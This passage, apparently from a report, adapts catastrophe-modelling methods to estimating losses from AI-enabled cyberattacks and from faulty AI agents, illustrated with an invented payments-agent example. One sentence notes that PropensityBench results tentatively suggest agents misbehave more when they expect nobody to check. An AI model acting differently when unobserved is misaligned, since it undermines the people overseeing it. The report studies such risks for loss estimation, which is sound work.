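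The rule keeps the total accurate, but it can mislead readers who look at individual steps. A firm can reasonably act on the finding that more attackers are getting in. But an AI company deciding which abilities to restrict might wrongly conclude that its model writes better phishing emails, when the gain came from gathering personal information. Gaining access was one of the most important steps in many of the late-2025 models, and some of the effect attributed to it may have come from preparation.

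The study leaves out AI companies' safeguards and assumes that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor later for the probability that an attacker gets this access. It should apply only to the loss that AI adds. If attacks cost $10 million a year without AI and $50 million with it, and 40% of attackers get access, the expected loss is

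$10 million + 40% × ($50 million − $10 million) = $26 million

Multiplying the whole $50 million by 40% would give $20 million. With perfect safeguards, the same calculation would give zero, which is wrong because cybercrime existed before AI.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar factor, an "exposure scalar". It is 1 for a model that the public can use through a company's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model with published weights. This isn't exposure in the catastrophe-modeling sense, because the firms at risk own the same property however the AI is released. The scalar also combines access with ability, since people who have the weights can remove safeguards and retrain the model. An analyst who had already raised the probability of success to allow for retraining would count it twice by using the full scalar.

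### One ability on both sides

A model that finds software flaws raises the hazard when criminals use it, and lowers vulnerability when software makers use it to fix the flaws first. AI companies therefore have to weigh the benefits to defenders, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The two effects have separate causal paths, so the same ability can enter both components under the rule proposed earlier, though the effects are difficult to measure.

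In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later. On tests that mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

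Recorded flaws can increase while vulnerability falls. If a program has 100 hidden flaws and its makers start finding and fixing 40 a year instead of 10, four times as many flaws will enter the public record each year, but 60 will remain after the first year instead of 90. An analyst who measured vulnerability by the number of recorded flaws would wrongly conclude that it had risen.

A patch protects a firm only once the firm installs it, and attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. The next table gives invented times, counted from the day a software maker releases a patch.

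| Situation | Days until attackers can exploit the flaw | Days until the firm installs the patch | Days open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Both sides are faster | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| The firm is much faster | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the second row, the firm patches sooner than before but is open to attack for longer. Its vulnerability to a given attacker has fallen, but the hazard has grown by more. Epoch AI concludes that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, firms would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warns that the costs may favour attackers. It expects the effect on systemic risk to depend on who has the best tools, the computing power to run them and an incentive to use them.

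Murray and colleagues did not model defenders' responses, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. That assumption is reasonable for a small firm that rarely updates its systems, but less so for large software makers, some of which had Mythos Preview before the public did.

### Attackers choose their targets

Defences can also change the hazard by diverting attackers to other targets. In an invented example, criminals make 100 attacks a year and choose the target with the highest expected gain, which is proportional to the damage they do. Attacks on large firms succeed 2% of the time, and a successful attack causes $5 million in damage, an average of $100,000 per attempt. Attacks on small firms succeed 10% of the time, and a successful attack causes $500,000 in damage, an average of $50,000 per attempt. The criminals therefore attack large firms, which lose $10 million a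 year.

The large firms then improve their defences, cutting the success rate to 0.8% and the expected loss to $40,000 per attempt. If the criminals kept attacking them at the same rate, the annual loss would fall to $4 million. Instead the criminals switch to small firms, and the annual loss falls to $5 million. The large firms' insurer no longer has these losses and may credit the new defences with saving $10 million, but half of that loss has moved to the small firms.

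SaferAI's study included small and large targets to see whether AI would lead attackers to more valuable ones, and the results were mixed. The modelled number of gangs attacking small firms with ransomware rose, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. For critical infrastructure, attackers shifted toward large facilities, but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones. Each scenario is a separate model, so an analyst adding up the losses would have to check that no gang was counted twice.

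Murray and colleagues note that a higher success rate makes attacks more profitable and might bring in more criminals. If an expert has already raised the estimated number of attackers to account for this, a modeller who later adds a formula for the same effect will count it twice.

### What loss records can show

If losses from a type of attack rise from $10 million to $20 million, the total alone does not show why. If the original $10 million came from 1,000 attempts, a 1% success rate and $1 million in damage per success, doubling any one of the three would raise it to $20 million. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations equally well.

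Each extra measurement rules out some explanations. Dividing total loss by the number of successful attacks gives the average damage per success, and dividing successes by attempts gives the success rate. Separating the attackers' skill from the targets' defences requires a further comparison, such as the one below, which uses invented success rates.

| Attackers | Old defences | New defences |
|---|---|---|
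| Without AI | 10% | 4% |
| With AI | 30% | 12% |

Suppose AI triples attackers' success rate from 10% to 30%, and new defences then cut it by 60%, to 12%. Loss records would show only the rise from 10% to 12%, which suggests that AI made little difference. To separate the two effects, researchers have to test new attackers against old defences or old attackers against new ones. They can run the first test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses, because the target stays the same from one AI model to the next.

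A field trial is harder to interpret. A group of firms might install a new defence in random order, so that the protected and unprotected firms otherwise differ only by chance. Suppose that before the trial each half of the group suffered 10 successful attacks a year, and that during it the protected half suffers 6 and the unprotected half 14. The defence appears to prevent 8 attacks, but the total is still 20 because attackers have moved to the unprotected firms.

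Interpreting counts of AI incidents requires knowing how much the systems were used, just as insurers need to know how many houses a storm hit. Suppose a model completes 10 million tasks in one year and 40 million in the next, while the share of incidents that people report rises from 20% to 40%. Reported incidents would then increase eightfold even if the rate of incidents per task stayed the same.

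| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 50 | 100 | Doubled |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 5 | 2.5 | Halved |
| All incidents per million tasks, after correcting for under-reporting | 25 | 6.25 | Down by three-quarters |

Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that the model had become more dangerous. The second row corrects for how widely the model is deployed, and the third also corrects for reporting. The number of tasks is a suitable measure of use for accidents, but measuring misuse requires an estimate of attempted attacks, because most users aren't attackers and many victims may never have used the model.

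Incident records also contain little information about AI's part in an attack. Jackson and colleagues report that the usual portals for tracking software flaws typically don't record it, even when other sources confirm it. As criminals adopt AI in less obvious ways, data on attacks without AI will become harder to find, and analysts will lose the baseline they need to estimate AI's effect. They could instead run an experiment in which only some participants have AI.

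Even the total loss is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, and an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Some of the gap comes from unreported crime and some from the difference in geographical coverage. The larger figure also includes spending on defence, so it would stay the same if firms spent an extra $10 billion and prevented $10 billion in theft, even though they had become less vulnerable.

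Better statistics can't separate components that influence each other without further assumptions or evidence. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that continually divides an AI system's risk among its datasets, hardware and models. They state that this division does not imply that the three are causally independent, or that the AI system's behaviour alone is enough to determine a unique division. The way the analyst calibrates the ratings determines which of the three any interaction is assigned to. The resulting shares can still help a company decide what to check first, but treating them as measurements of how much each part causes would be risky.

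### Does separating the components hide the danger?

Systems-safety researchers have a more basic objection to dividing risk into parts. As Hendrycks and Mazeika explain, older methods trace an accident through a chain of events to a root cause, but complex systems also have feedback loops, causes that reinforce themselves and influences that are hard to trace to any one failure. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and organisations that run it, so studying each part separately can miss what makes the system dangerous.

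Commercial pressure, for example, can affect all three components. A company racing a competitor might release a model early, give it broad permissions and cut back on human review. In a loss estimate, these changes appear as a higher event frequency, greater exposure and greater vulnerability. An accurate estimate could still lead to a poor remedy. If the company hired more reviewers but the pressure remained, managers might soon tell them to approve actions faster.

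The objection is persuasive against a model that treats its components as fixed and unrelated, but an analyst can include the relationships in the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where arrows join variables and each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. Jackson and colleagues say the proposal can represent the balance between attack and defence because it includes defences as variables. In the commercial pressure example, an analyst could add pressure as a variable with arrows to the release date, permissions and review.

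Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they can't have arrows running both from attacks to defences and from defences to attacks. Modelers usually get around this by giving each period its own variables. This year's attacks can then affect next year's defences, which affect next year's attacks.

The table below uses two invented rules. Attackers make 50% more attempts after any year with at least 40 successes, and firms halve the success rate after any year with more than 50 successes.

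| Year | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Successful attacks if defences and attempt growth stayed on their first-year course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 2,250 | 2% | 45 | 90 |
| 4 | 3,375 | 2% | 68 | 135 |

Ignoring the firms' response doubles the estimate by the fourth year. The number of attempts and the success rate both depend on what happened before, but they are still separate quantities in every row. The components can therefore be told apart within a year even if they influence each other from one year to the next. Modeling an attack in which both sides keep changing tactics would require time steps of hours or days.

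This approach needs much more information. The two rules above require four estimates. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities. If experts have to guess most of these, the detailed model may be less reliable than a simple one that the analyst updates often.

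The workshop participants largely favoured using several models with different assumptions. For instance, if the models give different estimates of the total loss but all rank faster patching above staff training, a firm can still use the ranking.

Another option is to ask experts to estimate the total risk directly, which lets them allow for feedback without describing it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group of experts about programs that spread from computer to computer. When they assumed the relevant AI ability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold. But the experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most, and estimates of total risk can't resolve that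 disagreement because they don't show which component each policy would change.

The objection is strongest for harms that build up without a distinct event. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their general methodology covers diffuse risks that cascade over time, and they give labour market disruption as an example. If thousands of firms each hire slightly fewer people because of AI, and lower spending then leads other firms to cut back, an analyst would struggle to say when one event ended and the next began, so event frequency would depend on an arbitrary choice.

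## Which conventions keep the components distinct?

When harm comes in distinct events, analysts can prevent most double counting by agreeing on bookkeeping rules before they estimate anything. The six conventions below are proposals that draw on catastrophe modelling and other fields, and no standards body has adopted them for AI.

1. Define the event, and the boundary where it meets the asset.
2. Measure intensity in a reference deployment, and never by the harm done.
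3. List every variable with one home, and justify any second entry by a separate causal path.
4. Record each safeguard once, and state whether the hazard estimate applies before or after it.
5. State which quantities rise and fall together, and model that dependence.
6. Publish the attribution method and the denominator of every rate.

### A faulty update to a payments agent

Suppose 500 firms use the same AI agent to pay their suppliers. About once every five years (0.2 events a year), the provider ships an update that makes the agent misread bank details. The update reaches 60% of the firms, or 300, before the provider withdraws it. Each firm has $2 million at stake, the amount it pays out before anyone notices the fault. The agent attempts 5 wrong payments in every 100, and nobody recovers the money. Requiring a person to approve each payment stops four-fifths of the wrong ones. All these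 figures are invented.

A firm that has the update therefore loses 1% of the value at stake with approval and 5% without it. The expected annual losses are

with approval: 0.2 × 300 × $2 million × 1% = $1.2 million

without approval: 0.2 × 300 × $2 million × 5% = $6 million

Now suppose an analyst reasons that an agent working without approval is a stronger hazard because it is more autonomous, and multiplies the hazard intensity by five. The share lost is proportional to the number of wrong payments, so it rises from 5% to 25%, and the estimate becomes $30 million. An analyst could easily do this with a ready-made score. *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, by kenhuangus, describes one from the software security group OWASP that adds autonomy levels to conventional severity scoring.

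The error could change a firm's decision. Averaged over all 500 firms, the correct annual loss is $2,400 with approval and $12,000 without it, so approval saves the average firm $9,600 a year. The faulty estimate puts the saving at $57,600. If a part-time approver cost $30,000 a year, a firm relying on the faulty estimate would hire one and lose about $20,000 a year on average.

### One event or 300?

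In this example, the update counts as one event, however many firms it reaches. The boundary between hazard and vulnerability is the moment the agent sends a payment instruction, before any person sees it. The hazard includes everything that affects the instruction up to that moment, and what happens to it afterwards is part of vulnerability.

Without an agreed definition, one team might count each affected firm separately and report 60 incidents a year. If a second team used that figure as the event frequency and multiplied it by 300 firms, the expected loss with approval would be $360 million a year, 300 times too high.

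The definition of an event can also determine who pays. Suppose a reinsurer covers losses above $1 million per event. With approval, the update costs $6 million in total. The reinsurer pays $5 million if that counts as one event, but nothing if each firm's $20,000 loss is a separate event. Insurance contracts use aggregation clauses to define when separate losses count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers writing AI policies specify the "unifying factors" in these clauses, which are the features the losses must share, such as a common cause.

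This convention requires someone to show what caused each loss, which health insurers already struggle to do. Rohatgi notes that symptoms from wildfire smoke can appear months after the fire, which makes it hard to attribute all the claims to a single event. A firm that finds a wrong payment at the end of the year may have the same trouble connecting it to an update in March, unless it kept a log of which version of the agent made each payment.

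### Intensity in a reference deployment

A reference deployment for the payments agent could consist of 10,000 standard invoices, fixed instructions, a dummy bank account and no human approval. The intensity of a faulty update is then the number of wrong payments the agent attempts per 100, which is 5 in this example. If the analyst measured intensity by money lost, the same update would score five times higher at firms without human approval than at firms with it. A provider with careless customers would then seem to ship worse updates than its competitors.

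The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology requires modellers to define a hurricane's intensity at landfall by a fixed measure, its highest one-minute sustained wind speed 10 metres above the surface. Wind measurements come from different heights and terrain and cover different lengths of time, so the commission also reviews how modellers adjust them to a common basis.

AI testers would need to make similar adjustments. If a firm receives many handwritten invoices, the agent might make 8 wrong payments per 100 there instead of 5. The analyst should record 8 as the intensity at that firm, along with the reason for the adjustment, and leave the damage function unchanged.

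A fixed test also goes out of date, and developers may tune their models to do well on it. When the testers replace the invoices, they have to run at least one older model on both the old and new sets so that readers can compare results from different years.

### One home for each variable

The next table is a register for the payments example.

| Variable | Home | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates a year | Event frequency | 0.2 |
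| Wrong payments attempted per 100 | Intensity | 5 |
| Share of firms that the update reaches | Footprint | 60% |
| Firms using the agent | Exposure | 500 |
| Value at stake at each firm | Exposure | $2 million |
| Approval by a person | Vulnerability | 1% lost with it, 5% without |

Autonomy has no row because the word covers ability, permissions and lack of review, which act on different components. In this example only review changes, and it already has a row. To keep the fivefold multiplier as well, the analyst would have to name a second way that review affects the loss. There isn't one, because the agent misreads the bank details whether or not someone checks the payment later.

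Some second entries are legitimate. Suppose that without approval the firms pay their bills faster, so $3 million goes out before anyone finds the fault. Removing approval then raises exposure as well as vulnerability, and the expected loss is $9 million a year. An analyst can check that the two effects are separate by imagining a cap that keeps payments at $2 million. The cap removes the extra $3 million of expected loss and leaves the other $6 million.

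The register might also differ for deliberate misbehaviour. If agents misbehave more when they expect nobody to check, as the PropensityBench results tentatively suggest, lack of review could make events more frequent too.

People can invent a plausible mechanism for almost anything, which weakens the rule. A second entry should therefore come with evidence, such as payment records from before and after a firm stopped requiring approval. Collecting this evidence takes time and may not be worthwhile for a minor variable.

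### Counting a safeguard once

The intensity of 5 wrong payments per 100 is the rate before approval. If a tester left approval switched on and recorded an intensity of 1, applying the damage function for firms with approval would count the approver's effect twice and give an expected loss of $240,000 a year instead of $1.2 million. Labeling the test result "before approval" or "after approval" would prevent this.

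Insurers could easily count the same safeguards twice when setting prices. Trout and colleagues recommend basing prices partly on performance test scores and also adjusting them for the safeguards a customer has in place. Both are sensible, but a customer that ran the test with its safeguards on would get two discounts for the same protection.

Testing without safeguards takes extra work and isn't always possible. Car engineers can rate a headlamp failure as if the backup circuit did not exist, but nobody can switch off refusals trained into a model without changing the model. In that case, the analyst can still label the hazard estimate "after refusals, before approval".

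Anyone using several safeguards has to test them together. Suppose an automatic filter and a human approver each stop 80% of wrong payments. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of wrong payments get past both, but if they miss exactly the same payments, 20% do, which is no better than using the approver alone.

### What rises and falls together?

Multiplying averages can misstate the expected loss here, as it did on the coast where the weakest houses stood in the windiest places. Suppose half of the 300 affected firms require approval and have $1 million each at stake, while the other half don't require it and have $3 million each at stake. The expected loss is $4.8 million a year, but multiplying the averages gives $3.6 million.

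Dependence can also matter a great deal when it leaves the expected loss unchanged. Suppose approval at each firm has a 20% chance of stopping no wrong payments and otherwise stops them all. If the 300 approvers work independently, about 60 firms lose $100,000 each, and an update nearly always costs between $4.6 million and $7.4 million. If all the firms use the same checking service and it fails everywhere at once, an update has an 80% chance of costing nothing and a 20% chance of costing $30 million. The average is $6 million per update in both cases, but an insurer with $10 million in reserve could cover the losses from independent failures and not the $30 million loss.

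Oasis LMF's *Pytools* describes two separate settings in the open-source modelling platform, one that correlates intensity across sites and one that correlates damage. In the payments example, the intensity setting would represent the effect of the common update, and the damage setting would represent the effect of the common checking service. If a modeller omits the settings, the software assumes both correlations are zero. For AI, it would be better to require the modeller to enter zero explicitly, because independence is a strong assumption when so many firms rely on a few providers.

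Data for these settings are hard to find. An analyst with no record of simultaneous failures will have to guess the correlation, and should then report the loss for a low and a high value.

### Publishing the method and the denominator

Suppose the provider doubles its customers to 1,000 firms and all of them stop requiring approval. The expected loss rises from $1.2 million to $12 million. The loss of approval accounts for $9.6 million of the increase if the analyst doubles the customers first, but $4.8 million if the analyst removes approval first. A provider that had advised its customers to drop approval would prefer to publish the smaller figure, and readers could not object unless they knew which order it had used.

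Rates need a stated denominator for similar reasons. If the provider ships 20 updates a year instead of 10, with the same care, the expected number of faulty updates doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, but the share of updates that are faulty stays at 2%.

GFDRR's *Loss DB schema*, an early database design from the World Bank's disaster-risk facility, requires a loss curve to include a period in years unless it already states frequency as a return period. The period matters because a 10% chance of exceeding some loss in one year means roughly once a decade, while a 10% chance in 50 years means about once in 475 years.

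For AI, the missing number is usually how much people use the systems. Trout and colleagues compare an index of AI incidents with an index of usage, then recalculate the ratio without one or two of the underlying data series. This is a good way to check whether a trend depends on a single source. Providers may be reluctant to publish each model's usage, but an auditor could see the counts and publish only the incident rate.

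### Three swap tests

An analyst can check a finished estimate by swapping one part of the example and seeing which quantities move.

| Swap | What must stay the same | Result for the $30 million estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Add 500 more users of the agent | Wrong payments per 100 at a firm that already used it | Passes, with 25 before and after |
| Use another model that attempts the same payments at the same firm | Share of value lost | Passes, with 25% for both models |
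| Move the same update and invoices from a firm with approval to one without | Wrong payments per 100 | Fails, because the figure rises from 5 to 25 |

Moving an event to another firm should change only exposure and vulnerability. The agent receives the same invoices and has the same fault, so it attempts the same wrong payments. Yet the estimate includes five times as many wrong payments at the firm without approval. The register already lists approval under vulnerability, so the analyst deletes the autonomy multiplier, and the estimated loss returns to $6 million.

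The other two swaps reveal different mistakes. Adding users would show whether an analyst had included reach in the intensity scale, because the intensity at the original firms would then rise with every new customer. Swapping the model would show whether the damage function assigned higher losses to a more capable model even when it did exactly the same things.

An estimate can pass all three tests and still be wrong. If the analyst had applied the fivefold multiplier at every firm, with or without approval, the intensity would be 25 everywhere and no swap would change it. Only a measurement in the reference deployment would show that the true figure is 5.

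FCHLPM uses comparable tests for hurricane models. Modelled wind speeds must fall as the ground gets rougher, "all other factors held constant". Its test data also include imaginary houses that differ in one respect, such as a 1989 timber-frame house with one storey and the same house with two. An AI standard could similarly provide imaginary firms, such as two that differ only in whether a person approves payments.

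Outsiders can run these tests only if they can see intensity separately from loss. Some commercial hurricane and earthquake software allows this. Verisk's *Event Intensities pane* describes how users can export an event's intensity at particular locations and compare it with the modelled losses there. If a vendor gave only one loss figure per firm, an auditor could not find the autonomy error.

### What do existing data formats enforce?

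In Oasis, the separation is part of the file structure. The table shows how the payments example could fit into it.

| Oasis data | Contents in a catastrophe model | Contents for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence file | When events happen | Faulty updates, 0.2 a year on average |
| Footprint file | Intensity for each event and area | 5 wrong payments per 100 wherever the update is installed |
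| Vulnerability file | Damage for each intensity and asset type | At that intensity, 1% with approval and 5% without |
| Item file | Area and asset type of each item | Each firm's software version, and whether it requires approval |
| Coverage data | Insured value | $2 million per firm |

Oasis LMF says that an "area" can be a grid cell, a postcode or anything else, because the calculation uses only its identification number. All the firms running one version of the agent could therefore form an area.

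The footprint file has no column for approval. To enter the autonomy multiplier, the analyst would have to split the firms with the faulty version into two areas, one with approval and one without, and give the same update a different intensity in each. The format can't prevent that, but a reviewer could notice the split and ask for the reason. Users must also make some checks themselves. For example, a damage function must give either shares of value or absolute amounts, but according to Oasis LMF, there is no automatic check for a mixture of the two.

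The Risk Data Library Standard offers much weaker protection. It is a common format for describing disaster datasets that distinguishes hazard, exposure, vulnerability and loss. The library now lists nearly 10,000 datasets in this format, according to GFDRR (2026). But the standard covers only the descriptions. The draft published in May does not seek to standardise what the datasets contain, according to GFDRR's *Risk Data Library Standard v1.0 open for review* (2026). Someone could label a file "hazard" and fill it with scores based on past damage.

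An earlier version of the library's database left some important fields optional. GFDRR's *Vulnerability DB schema* requires every damage function to state its hazard type, asset type and country, but not the name or units of the intensity measure, or how it was obtained (recorded, surveyed or simulated). A user could therefore find a damage function for wind and not know whether it needs gust or sustained speeds. In the loss schema, the links from a loss estimate to its hazard, exposure and vulnerability data are also optional.

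Optional fields make it easier to contribute old or incomplete data, which helps a library achieve wide coverage. AI loss estimates have little old data to accommodate, so it would be reasonable to make fields for the intensity measure, its units and the safeguards in place compulsory from the start. A universal format is probably unrealistic. *Data schemas for multiple hazards, exposure and vulnerability*, which tested a set of formats on data for Tanzania, concludes that no single set will suit every purpose and that users will need tools to convert between them.

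### Vulnerability to a lawsuit

Many AI losses will reach firms through the courts, where hazard intensity has no physical measure like wind speed. Verisk has developed what it describes as the first vulnerability functions for large liability events, such as the litigation over opioids or PFAS chemicals. The method simulates court verdicts, identifies which companies are liable and calculates each one's share of the payout. Verisk planned to add the functions to its liability modelling platform, Arium, in early 2026. It says Arium catalogues more than 300 known events.

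The method assumes that plaintiffs prefer to sue large companies and that large companies pay a bigger share of the verdict. Company size therefore enters the calculation twice, which is legitimate because being sued and being told to pay are separate steps. The analyst should estimate the payout share only from companies that plaintiffs sued. An estimate based on all companies would already include the chance of being sued, so the calculation would count that chance twice.

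A payout share differs from a damage function because it depends on who else has to pay. Suppose a court orders two companies to pay $100 million in proportion to their revenues of $3 billion and $1 billion. They owe $75 million and $25 million. If the plaintiffs also sue a company with revenue of $4 billion, the original two owe only $37.5 million and $12.5 million, although neither company has changed and the harm is the same. A house's damage in a storm doesn't normally depend on who else owns a house nearby.

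Verisk's announcement also gives no measure of intensity. The total harm to plaintiffs might work, since it is separate from what any one defendant pays, but the size of the verdict would not, because it is already a loss. In the case of the payments agent, a court might put more blame on a firm that had stopped requiring approval. Approval would then affect the firm's losses in a second way, through its liability to others.

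### Where do the conventions break down?

The swap between models can fail when a safeguard shares a model's weaknesses. Suppose the firms replace their human approvers with software built on the same model as the payments agent. Like the bank's model that reviewed its own code, the software misses the same errors as the agent, so it approves every wrong payment and the firms lose 5% instead of 1%. If the agent ran on a different model that attempted as many wrong payments, the firms might lose only 1%. The analyst can fix this by splitting the intensity into errors that the checker can detect and errors that it can't. That requires testing every combination of agent and checker, which is 100 tests for ten models that can serve as either.

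Some harms have no measure of intensity apart from the damage they do. Bad legal advice, for example, has no scale comparable to wrong payments per 100. Even where a scale exists, there may be no data for a damage function. When a natural hazard has no damage function, GFDRR reports how much is exposed each year to a hazard above some threshold. In the payments example, 0.2 × 300 × $2 million gives $120 million a year exposed to at least 5 wrong payments per 100. This figure is valid as long as nobody mistakes it for the loss, which here is at most a twentieth as large.

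The conventions also describe one period at a time. If criminals learn that many firms have stopped requiring approval, they may start sending false invoices, and a safeguard classed under vulnerability then begins to affect event frequency. The register can include this new path only after someone notices it, so an estimate of deliberate attacks needs frequent revision.

A single firm with a simple choice doesn't need most of these conventions. A manager deciding whether to keep an approval step could run the agent with and without it on the same invoices and compare the losses, without separating the components. The conventions are worth the effort when the numbers come from different parties, such as a developer that measures the hazard, a customer that knows its own controls and an insurer that has to combine them.
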